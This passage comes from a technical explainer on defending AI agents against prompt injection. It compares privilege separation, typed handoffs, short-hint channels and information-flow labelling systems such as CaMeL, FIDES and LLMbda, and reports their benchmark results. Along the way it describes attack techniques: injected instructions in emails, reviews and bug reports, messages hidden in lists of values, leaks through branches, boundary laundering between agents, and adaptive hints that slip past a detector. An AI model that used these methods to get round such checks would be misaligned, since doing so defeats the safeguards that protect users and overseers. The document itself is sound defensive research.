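| PFI | 1.49 | 0% |
| Ordinary agent with an alert for every tool call | 4.11 | 0% |

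The zeros depend on counting every alert as a stopped attack, even though a user might approve the action. PFI asks users for fewer decisions than an agent that checks every call, but more than one alert per task could still cause approval fatigue. For the support agent, every reply based on an email would trigger an alert unless the shop relaxed the rules. The comparison also puts IsolateGPT at a disadvantage because it includes attacks within a single app, which Wu and colleagues did not claim to stop.

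With PFI, the agent completed 61.86% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 12.37% for the ordinary agent. Ignoring attacks, the ordinary agent completed 81.44%, so PFI reduced utility by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed. In about three quarters of them, the trusted agent had misused an identifier or asked the untrusted agent a poor question. Models that handle these identifiers better could recover some of this loss without weakening the separation. PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens.

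### The OpenClaw experiment

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested how much protection comes from separating the agents and how much from restricting the format of their messages. They ran GPT-5 mini on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and used attacks from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages.

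Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge, 649 (2.83%) also worked against a single OpenClaw agent. Cheng and Tsao ran those 649 against three defended versions:

| Design | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that summarizes emails as JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, without JSON formatting | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with JSON formatting | 0 | 0% |

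In the two-agent versions, the first agent reads the emails and can only store a summary. The second agent reads the summary but not the emails, and it can send messages. In the versions that use JSON, the fields are sender, subject, summary and action items. A single agent that writes JSON still reads the attack and can still send messages, which explains why formatting alone helped much less.

This separation is looser than Willison's, because the agent with the tools reads text that the other agent wrote. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, calls a similar arrangement "dual-LLM", so developers can't tell from the name alone which protection a product has. In the full OpenClaw design, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. A checking program logged suspicious phrases but didn't block the summaries containing them. The second agent didn't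 act on the injected content in these tests, but the design didn't prevent it from doing so.

The zero therefore describes how one model behaved on a fixed set of attacks. If future attacks resembled these 649, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, so the difference between two successes and none is too small to show that JSON adds protection to the two-agent design. The set also favours every defence somewhat, because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had beaten the single agent. A model's replies vary, so some of those attacks might have failed on a second try with no defence.

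A fixed set of attacks also can't show how well the design would resist an attacker who knows about it, and attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests did much better when they adapted to a defence. The challenge's participants wrote their attacks for a single assistant and had no reason to write instructions that would survive being summarized. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test attacks adapted to their design. The shop could take the experiment as good evidence for removing the payment tool from the agent that reads email, but it would still need to stop free text from reaching the agent that keeps the tool.

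## Passing typed values instead of free text

The shop can keep free text away from the planner, which has the payment tool, by letting the reader model return only typed values, such as a number or a choice from a list. The planner can then act on an email's contents without seeing any words the sender wrote. The dual-LLM pattern already permits this for fixed categories, and supporting more types makes more tasks possible. The protection depends on which types the developer allows.

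### What "structured output" can mean

Developers use terms such as "structured output" for several different requirements. Suppose the reader has to report on an email about a broken vase:

| Requirement | A reply that meets it | What a sender who steers the reader can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The reply parses as JSON | Any JSON, with any fields | Any text |
| The reply satisfies a schema | An order number and a written summary | Any text, inside the summary |
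| The reply satisfies a schema that has no free text | An order number, "refund" from a list of request types, and *true* for damage | A false order number, request type or claim of damage |

According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's older JSON mode ensures only that a reply is valid JSON, while its newer feature also makes the reply fit the developer's schema. Both allow free text unless the developer leaves out text fields.

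Providers enforce schemas through constrained decoding. A model generates one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. At each step, the software excludes any token that would break these rules and chooses from the rest. After the field name "damaged", for example, the model can only continue with *true* or *false*, whatever instructions the email contains.

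After the model has finished, a validation library such as Pydantic for Python compares the reply with the declared fields and types. It raises an error if the reply doesn't match, so the program can reject it or try again.

An application may need to check values in code as well as use constrained decoding, which doesn't always enforce the whole schema. Anthropic's grammar doesn't enforce number ranges, string lengths or maximum array lengths. Most of its helper libraries move these limits into the description that the model receives. Some then check the reply in code, but one of the TypeScript helpers doesn't. OpenAI enforces number ranges and array lengths, except on fine-tuned models. Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists length and size limits for arrays and objects as unenforced. A developer who switches providers could therefore lose a limit without noticing.

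OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a reply may also break a schema the provider supports when the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit. A refusal is free text that the model wrote after reading the email. If the orchestration layer forwarded it to the planner, perhaps inside an error message, the email could influence the planner through free text, which the schema was meant to prevent. Anthropic adds that a choice from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, so code should match it to the developer's own spelling before passing it on.

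### Valid strings that carry an attack

A string field can pass every check and still contain an injected instruction. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own design, *AgentSys*. Before calling a tool, their main agent declares the fields it wants back, such as a colleague's name and email address. A short-lived worker agent then reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. The permitted types include strings, and the main agent checks only that the result parses as JSON, so the schema guides the worker but is not enforced.

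The design still helps. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, isolating the workers reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, but it also reduced utility from 63.54% to 56.10%. Adding one model that checks the workers' tool calls and another that removes instructions from suspicious text lowered the attack rate to 0.78% and restored utility. Isolation helps partly because the main agent no longer keeps the attacker's full text in its context. In tasks with four tool calls, the undefended agent followed 60.53% of injections that arrived in the first result but only 15.38% of those in the second.

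Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys also withstood adaptive attackers. That result depends on how the models behaved, because the types don't rule out an attack. The JSON summaries in Cheng and Tsao's OpenClaw experiment had the same weakness, because the summary and action item fields held text.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed lists of choices, fixed schemas and required field names to eliminate free-form channels between workflow steps. Only fixed lists remove free text by themselves, because a schema with required field names can still include a free-text field. OpenAI says structured outputs and isolation don't fully remove the risk.

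### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob and colleagues remove free text from the channel. In their design, type-directed privilege separation, the reader may send the planner only these types:

| Type | Example for the shop | Reason for allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Order number | It holds a number, not a command |
| Floating-point number | Amount claimed | It holds a number, not a command |
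| Boolean | Whether the customer reports damage | It has only two values |
| Choice from a fixed list | Type of request | The developer has vetted every option |

The reader can combine several values in one reply, which Jacob and colleagues call a "handoff". They enforce its schema with providers' structured outputs. The reader can also put free text in a variable that the planner passes on without seeing its contents, as in the dual-LLM pattern.

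In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) rank types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean carries less than a choice from a longer list, and a string has no upper limit. In one of their examples, an assistant must create a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The planner has the reader answer yes or no and looks at the answer. If it is yes, the reader extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. The planner's decision depends on only one bit from the emails, but a malicious sender can still choose what the event says.

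### Measuring a product review in bits

The first of Jacob and colleagues' three case studies uses WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. An agent searches the store for a product that matches the user's request and buys it. The attacker adds an injection to a review of the right product to make the agent choose a different product.

In the defended version, the reader turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Each integer has 11 possible values, so a review has 11 × 11 = 121 possible results. A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so the reader's output carries at most log₂ 121 ≈ 6.92 bits, however long the review is. That is slightly more than the log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits that one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can carry.

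The agent then takes the median of each score across all the reviews. The median of whole numbers from 0 to 10 is a whole or half number, so it has at most 21 possible values. The two medians have at most 21² = 441 combinations, or about 8.8 bits, however many reviews there are. The number of reviews is also visible to the planner.

The median also limits each reviewer's influence. Suppose four honest reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 9 and 9. If an attacker adds a fifth review with any score, the median will stay between 8 and 9. If the agent used the mean instead, a score of 0 would lower it from 8.25 to 6.6. But an attacker who posts five false reviews outnumbers the honest customers and can set the median to any whole number in the range.

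The planner still reads the rest of the product page as text, because the study treats only the reviews as untrusted. On a marketplace where sellers write their own product descriptions, a seller could put an injection in a description and bypass the restriction to integers.

### Limits on lists and numbers

Jacob and colleagues give arrays a small maximum length to prevent "decoding attacks". A long list of harmless values can encode a message, such as numbers that stand for letters, and the planner might decode it.

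The risk can be estimated from their second case study, an agent that arranges meetings by email. The reader turns the other person's emails into a list of suggested times, choosing each from fixed one-hour slots. A week of slots between 8:00 and 17:00 contains 63, so each entry carries at most log₂ 63 ≈ 6 bits. Five suggestions carry about 30 bits, but a list of 100, with repeats, could carry about 598, enough for 91 keyboard characters. A planner probably would not notice a message hidden in a list of times, let alone obey it, but a short maximum list length makes the question unimportant. Code could also sort the list and remove duplicates, leaving one yes-or-no fact per slot, or 63 bits in total.

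An integer needs a limit for the same reason, since it could otherwise have thousands of digits. Anthropic's grammar enforces neither number ranges nor maximum array lengths, so the orchestration layer has to check both. Microsoft gives similar advice about the arguments a model supplies to tools. Jacob and colleagues don't give a maximum list length when they describe the designs in their calendar and bug-fixing studies.

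Even if each handoff is limited, someone who keeps sending emails can pass on more information over time, because the calendar agent gets a new list after each one.

### A bug report without its words

Jacob and colleagues' third case study is harder because a bug report explains a problem in words, and on a public software project anyone can submit one. The undefended agent reads the report and runs shell commands to repair the code. The defended version divides the work:

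1. A reader agent investigates the report in its own copy of the code. It returns the type of bug and the expected difficulty of the repair, both from fixed lists, and a list of suspicious places in the code. For each place it gives a file number, line numbers and a role from another fixed list.
2. Ordinary code replaces the file numbers with file names. A planning agent that hasn't seen the report then writes three repair plans, using this handoff and a clean copy of the code.
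3. A judge model that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and repairs another clean copy.

The judge reads the full report, and the privileged agent never sees it. The report may contain an injection, but the judge can only choose among three plans written by a model that hasn't read the injection, so its choice passes on at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information.

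| Case study and model | Test cases | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 500 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 100 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In the first two studies, the typed values preserved the information the agents needed, although the shopping agent rarely found the ideal product even without a defence. In the bug-fixing study, the defended agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They also had to test many versions of the bug-fixing schema on a separate set of bugs, and a developer with a different task would have to design a new schema.

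The zero results mainly confirm that the programs followed the design. The injections were fixed texts that told the agent to leave a product page, reveal a calendar or create a file. None of these texts could pass through a field that accepts only a bounded integer or a value from a fixed list.

### False values of the right type

Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead an agent with false information. They don't count these attacks as prompt injection because an agent that acts on, for example, a false score is still doing its task. This makes their security claim precise, but the excluded attacks could achieve some of the same goals as prompt injection.

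In the shopping study, for example, the attacker wanted the agent to reject a product. The injection told the agent to leave the page, but this failed because the agent received only integers. An attacker could instead persuade the reader to return a support score of 0, or write a dishonest review that deserves a 0. Either way, a valid value would push the agent toward rejecting the product. The median limits the effect of one such review, but the study's fixed injection wasn't designed to test this.

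The bug-fixing agent has a similar weakness. A malicious report could make the reader identify working code as faulty, and the privileged agent might then change it. The attacker couldn't dictate the new code, but a bad repair could still do damage.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of the harm they can do. If the shop issued a refund whenever the reader returned *true* for damage, a sender could steal money by controlling that single bit. Typed values prevent the sender from giving the planner new instructions, but a false value can still trigger a harmful action. The refund function therefore still needs its own checks on the order, the customer and the amount.

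Small types make these risks easier to check. A developer can ask what would happen if an attacker chose the value of each field, and can run the planner on every combination of two scores from 0 to 10, which would be impossible for every written summary a model could produce.

### Twin Agent's short hints

Some tasks need details that a fixed schema can't express. Twin Agent (Hu et al., July 2026) allows a small amount of free text for these tasks. Its Safe Agent has the tools but can't see untrusted content. Its Explore Agent can see that content and the Safe Agent's history, but can only send hints.

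The idea comes from residual coding, a compression method that transmits only what the receiver can't already predict. The Explore Agent has access to the Safe Agent's actions so far, so it can send a hint with only the fact needed for the next step, such as which function fails. Software blocks or shortens hints over a set length (200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 in the other tests), and a separate model blocks hints that look like injections.

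This preserved far more utility than typed values did in bug fixing:

| Test | Model | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Customer-relations and finance tasks | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
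| Customer-relations and finance tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

The bug-fixing results aren't directly comparable with Jacob and colleagues' because the two teams selected different bugs from the same benchmark. Still, with the same model, Twin Agent lost no utility while the typed design lost about a third. Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo hides a loss on workplace-chat tasks, where its utility was 66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the ordinary agent, but it did better on travel and banking. In bug fixing, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

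In exchange, Twin Agent gives up the guarantee that the attacker's words can't reach the agent with the tools. A hint of 100 keyboard characters can carry up to 657 bits, which is enough for a short command and about 95 times as much as one product review in the shopping study. Hu and colleagues say the design has no formal guarantee. Its security depends on their assumption that a short injection can rarely both get past the detector and persuade a strong model.

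They tested this assumption with an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. An automated search wrote short hints designed to make the Safe Agent perform a harmful action. The attackers then added one hint to each bug report, with an instruction to copy it word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. Over complete tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). It had never done so when Hu and colleagues tested single steps, so single-step tests can underestimate the risk.

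Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none worked again. They conclude that success was partly random. But even if every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 reruns would fail about 7% of the time, so the reruns don't show that the true rate is much lower. To limit cost, the researchers also left out attacks that adapt over several turns. Such an attack might spread an instruction across several hints.

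Longer hints improved utility in a small test on 20 bugs but also made attacks more successful. The operator can therefore balance utility against security by changing the hint length, which is much easier than redesigning a schema.

The shop should use typed values for refunds because the payment agent needs little more than an order number and a request type. Hints would be more useful for an agent that uses customers' bug reports to fix the shop's website, as long as the agent works in a sandbox without the shop's keys and a programmer reviews each change before it goes live.

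## Tracking where each value came from

Typed values limit what a stranger's email can pass on, but a program may still use a valid value in the wrong place. An account number has the same format whether it came from the shop's records or from a thief. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, attaches a label to every value, updates the labels as the program computes, and checks them before a value reaches a sink.

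### Labels and how they combine

A label usually covers two properties. Integrity concerns whether an attacker may have influenced the value, and confidentiality concerns who may see it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use a simple scheme with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. Each label is a set of these marks, so there are four:

| Label | Meaning | Example in the shop |
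|---|---|---|
| {} | Trusted and public | The returns policy |
| {U} | Untrusted and public | An account number in a stranger's email |
| {S} | Trusted and secret | The price and payment status in an order record |
| {U, S} | Untrusted and secret | A customer's private delivery note |

A value labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*, written *a* ⊑ *b*, if every mark in *a* is also in *b*. A value computed from two others gets the join of their labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, which contains every mark in either label. Values therefore gain marks as the program runs but don't lose them.

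Suppose a customer emails a request for a refund to a particular bank account number. The program builds a refund request from that number, which is untrusted (U), and the private order record, which is secret (S), so the request's label is {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}. The payment tool accepts secret data but not untrusted data, so its policy requires a label that may flow to {S}. The tool refuses the request because its label contains U and {S} does not. The check uses only the label, so an attacker can't pass it by making the account number look plausible.

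The tool could also check each field separately. The amount comes from the order record, so it has the label {S} and passes, but the account number has the label {U} and fails. If the shop took the account number from its own payment records, both fields would pass. To protect secrets, a tool that posts on a public page could accept only data whose label may flow to {U}, which would allow a stranger's text but not an order record.

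A program can't determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's reply, so it must treat the reply as influenced by all of them. In LLMbda, the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, each conversation with a model carries a label that joins those of all its messages, and every reply inherits it. A single untrusted email therefore makes all later replies in that conversation untrusted. For this reason, labels work best with separate models, so that the planner's conversation can stay trusted.

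### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds labels to the dual-LLM pattern, which by itself doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data in a tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL closes this gap:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the reader model, which returns a structured value.
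4. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and carries this information over to anything computed from the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they are records about a value. Unlike the refund objects described earlier, they give no permissions to a component that holds them.

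Tracking sources and readers allows more precise rules than U and S. For example, the permitted readers of a calendar event might be the user and the people invited. The event's description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. One of CaMeL's policies permits a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

If a shop employee asked CaMeL to refund the order in the latest email, the planner's program would fetch the email, have the reader extract an order number, look up the order and call the refund tool. CaMeL's interpreter records that the number came from the email, so the shop's policy can reject the number, or accept it only if the verified customer placed that order.

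### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses labels and selectively hides untrusted data from the planner. They reported that it could perform a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss of utility. Microsoft has since made it a product feature, on the principle that an injection can make an agent do anything its user could make it do.

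Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework. Developers have to label two kinds of tools:

| Kind of tool | What the developer declares | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that supply data | Whether each item is trusted, and whether it is public, private or "user identity", the level for personal data and credentials | Emails are untrusted; order records are private |
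| Tools that act | Whether the tool accepts untrusted data, and the highest level of confidentiality it accepts | The refund tool refuses untrusted data; a tool that answers public reviews accepts only public data |

The framework then combines labels by keeping the most restrictive value of each property (the join). Before a tool runs, the framework compares the tool's declared limits with the current label, and if they conflict, it blocks the call and returns an error. Microsoft also lets developers send such calls to a person, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the conflict and can override the block. The framework logs every violation by default.

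Microsoft's example is an agent that handles public bug reports. An injected instruction in a report tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but the file's private label then becomes part of the current label. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment even though the model has obeyed the attacker.

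While CaMeL's policies check each argument's label, Agent Framework checks the combined label of everything the model has read during the run. This makes sense when the planner reads untrusted text directly, because that text could influence any argument. But once the shop's agent had read one email, it couldn't issue any refund for the rest of the run, even one an employee had requested. If the shop sent every blocked refund to a manager instead, the manager could develop approval fatigue. Microsoft acknowledges that the rule can be too conservative and is considering labels for individual messages.

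The default setting reduces this problem with the dual-LLM pattern, so the planner receives only references to untrusted results and to the reader's answers about them.

Forgetting to label a tool can defeat these protections. According to the May announcement, the framework treats an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That description is correct for integrity but not for confidentiality, because the output is still treated as public. If the shop's programmers forgot to label the order lookup, the framework would treat customers' records as public and let the agent post them. The shop can and should change the default to private.

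### Leaks through branches

A program can reveal a secret without copying it, which is called an implicit flow. For example, if a program sends an email only when an account balance is above some threshold, anyone who sees the email learns something about the balance, whatever the email contains. The usual protection is to treat everything a program does inside a branch as secret if the branch depends on a secret. CaMeL does this, so it would block that email.

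Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses a less direct version, which they adapted from an example that Fenton published in 1974. It uses two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, that both start out true and public:

| Step in the program | If the balance is above the threshold | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, make *tmp* false | *tmp* becomes false and secret | *tmp* stays true and public |
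| If *tmp* is true, make *rich* false | Nothing happens, so *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and stays public |
| If *rich* is true, send an email | The program sends it | The program doesn't send it |

At the end, *rich* shows whether the balance was above the threshold, but its label is public either way. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it. When the balance is high, leaving *rich* unchanged reveals this, but CaMeL has no assignment to label.

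LLMbda prevents this kind of leak by stopping a program that tries to change public state inside a secret branch. In the example, this rule would stop the program at the first step if the balance was high. Anyone who noticed the stop would still learn one bit, namely that the balance was above the threshold.

Such leaks can add up in CaMeL because its interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one more bit, so enough attempts could reveal an entire secret. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but gives no formal guarantee.

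An outside attacker can't easily exploit these gaps, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before untrusted text could influence it. But a planner might produce a similar pattern by accident, since programs often use a variable to record whether something happened. The CaMeL paper doesn't prove that the tracking is sound, and it names formal treatment as important future work.

FIDES deliberately leaves out some implicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove "explicit secrecy", which covers secrets that a program copies or computes with but not those it reveals through its choice of branch. FIDES can also let Booleans and choices from short lists pass a policy because they carry little information, though Costa and colleagues didn't use this option in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether such a value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

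### LLMbda's noninterference theorem

Garby and colleagues' main theorem concerns an observer who can see only values up to a certain label. Changing any inputs that this observer can't see doesn't affect the probabilities of what the observer can see, apart from differences caused by runs that don't finish. For example, if the observer sees only trusted values and every run finishes, an attacker can rewrite every email in the shop's mailbox without changing which refunds the program marks as trusted.

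The theorem is about probabilities because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It applies to every LLMbda program that doesn't relabel data, including agents that write and run new code, whereas Costa and colleagues proved noninterference for one fixed kind of agent loop.

The exception for unfinished runs is necessary because hidden data may affect whether a program finishes. A run that a policy check stops also counts as unfinished, so a refusal can reveal something. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. If runs fail to finish with probability *p* for one set of hidden inputs and *q* for another, then

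Δ ≤ (*p* + *q*) / 2

where Δ is half the total difference between the two sets of outcome probabilities. With *p* = 2% and *q* = 4%, for example, Δ is at most 3%. If every run finishes, Δ is zero.

The proof uses a second version of the language that replaces any computation with a blank value as soon as its label exceeds what the observer can see. This version can't depend on the hidden inputs, so it gives the same probabilities for both sets of inputs. It also gives every visible outcome at least as much probability as the real language does, because skipping a computation removes a chance to get stuck. The real language's probabilities for the two sets therefore have the same upper limit, and can differ only by the probability lost to unfinished runs.

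Strict noninterference would prevent much useful work. For example, the shop may want to use an email's category in the subject line of its reply, even though the sender influenced the category. LLMbda therefore has an *endorse* operation that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, though it does weaken integrity.

An attacker normally can't exploit endorsement by getting the agent to run malicious code, because code built from untrusted data runs in an untrusted context, and anything it endorses keeps that context's label. This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the data it builds the code from. Garby and colleagues suggest two restricted versions of *endorse*. One refuses to endorse a value twice. The other accepts only values from a fixed list of *n* choices, to limit the attacker's influence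 to log₂ *n* bits. They haven't formally proved what either restriction achieves.

Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirms both theorems. It also confirms that the interpreter follows the rules the theorems describe. This guarantee is unusually strong because the verified interpreter is the program that runs the agent and calls the model, so programmers don't have to translate a proved design into unproved code.

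The proof assumes that the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. It doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network or the code that connects LLMbda to AgentDojo. The theorems also treat all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent exchanges data with outside services. They don't establish that the shop's labels are correct, either. If a programmer wrongly labels emails as trusted, LLMbda will track them as trusted.

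### The banking experiment

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its planner first tests and corrects its program on invented data, where untrusted text can't influence it. The planner then writes a final version, which the agent runs on the real data without retries, avoiding the leak in CaMeL's loop. The program may endorse data, but the planner must decide to allow this before the program reads anything untrusted.

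The test combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times with three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Only two attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with two of the models, though some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish:

| System | Model | Utility without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
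| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved its utility. With its checks on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. But the experiment used only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, which is too wide to show that the two are equal.

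The comparison also favours Randori because its policies are less strict than CaMeL's and its planner can endorse data that a policy would otherwise reject. Without endorsement, Randori scored 10 to 12 percentage points lower. The looser policies may explain part of its remaining lead over CaMeL with policies on, so the results don't show that a sound language alone keeps the performance loss from security small.

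The loss of utility also occurs in systems other than CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system written in Haskell, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. Some tasks require data flows that any strict policy would forbid.

Most of the security came from separating the planner from the untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that wouldn't appear in a sensible program for the task, so it would normally fail without any labels. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels, and Randori's two failures were among the 423 runs of these combinations. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

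Separation can also fail unexpectedly when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. In two runs with CaMeL's policies off, the planner responded to such a request by writing a program that could match each instruction to a tool. The planner had never read the file, but whoever wrote the file could choose the tools and so had nearly as much control as a planner. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with policies on.

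### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL can detect a violation at the last step of a long program, after earlier steps have sent messages or spent money on model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every possible next step. It labels each point with the tool called there and whether the tool's arguments are trusted. A model checker then searches the whole map for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner and requests a corrected program.

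These rules can cover whole sequences of actions. The shop could require the agent to look up an order before refunding it. It could also require the agent to either resolve every complaint it opens or pass it to a manager before finishing. CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they can't naturally require something to happen later.

Some information, such as who may read a file, isn't available until the program runs. CaMeLoT therefore treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and leaves most confidentiality checks to CaMeL. It also assumes that a loop may stop or continue at any point, so it may reject safe programs.

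CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues examined. They then ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In 22 tasks, both systems permitted a program that didn't do what the user wanted. In the other 75, the systems agreed on 59, permitting 42 programs and blocking 17. CaMeLoT permitted nine that CaMeL blocked and blocked seven that CaMeL permitted. These results show that CaMeLoT can often predict CaMeL's decision, including its false alarms. They don't show how well either system stops an attacker, because the tasks included no attacks.

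In another test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often developers would need it.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A model proposes requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "this tool must run after that one", and ordinary code turns them into logical formulas. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. A mistake here could block a correct program or let through one that leaves out part of the job.

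### Several agents working together

Labels can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the shop's main agent uses a mail agent and a payment agent, and all three run CaMeL. The mail agent returns a summary of a stranger's complaint, which the main agent correctly labels as untrusted. The main agent's program then puts the summary into a message asking the payment agent to handle the complaint. The payment agent treats this message as its user's request, so its planner reads the stranger's words as trusted instructions.

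*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this "boundary laundering" and demonstrates it with three CaMeL agents that had to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database. An injected instruction in the database left the first two agents' programs unchanged, but made the third also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The paper also proves that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, provided the agents can pass one tool's result to another.

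Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads the instruction but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and keeps the labels on the variables when they reach the next agent. In the shop, the main agent would send the payment agent the instruction "handle the attached complaint", with the summary as a variable.

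Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 tasks under attack with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the attacks were too weak to test the newest models properly. But every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, which is good evidence that multi-CaMeL fixes the right flaw.

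On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL separately in each agent lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the first loss was 13.4 points and the second was 0.85. Most failures occurred because the planner had to finish its program before seeing any data.

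The researchers tested multi-CaMeL without policies on the data in tool calls, so their results show only that untrusted text couldn't add new actions to a plan. The text could still determine which of the plan's existing branches an agent took. LLMbda's noninterference would prevent this unless the program endorsed the data. Enabling policies would probably reduce utility further, as it did in the banking tests.

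Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's gap in tracking implicit flows. An instruction could depend on untrusted data through a branch not taken, and the interpreter might still treat it as trusted. The shop could limit this risk by putting all customer data in variables and having its programmers write a short list of the instructions agents may send each other.

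## Tasks in which untrusted text has to decide the action

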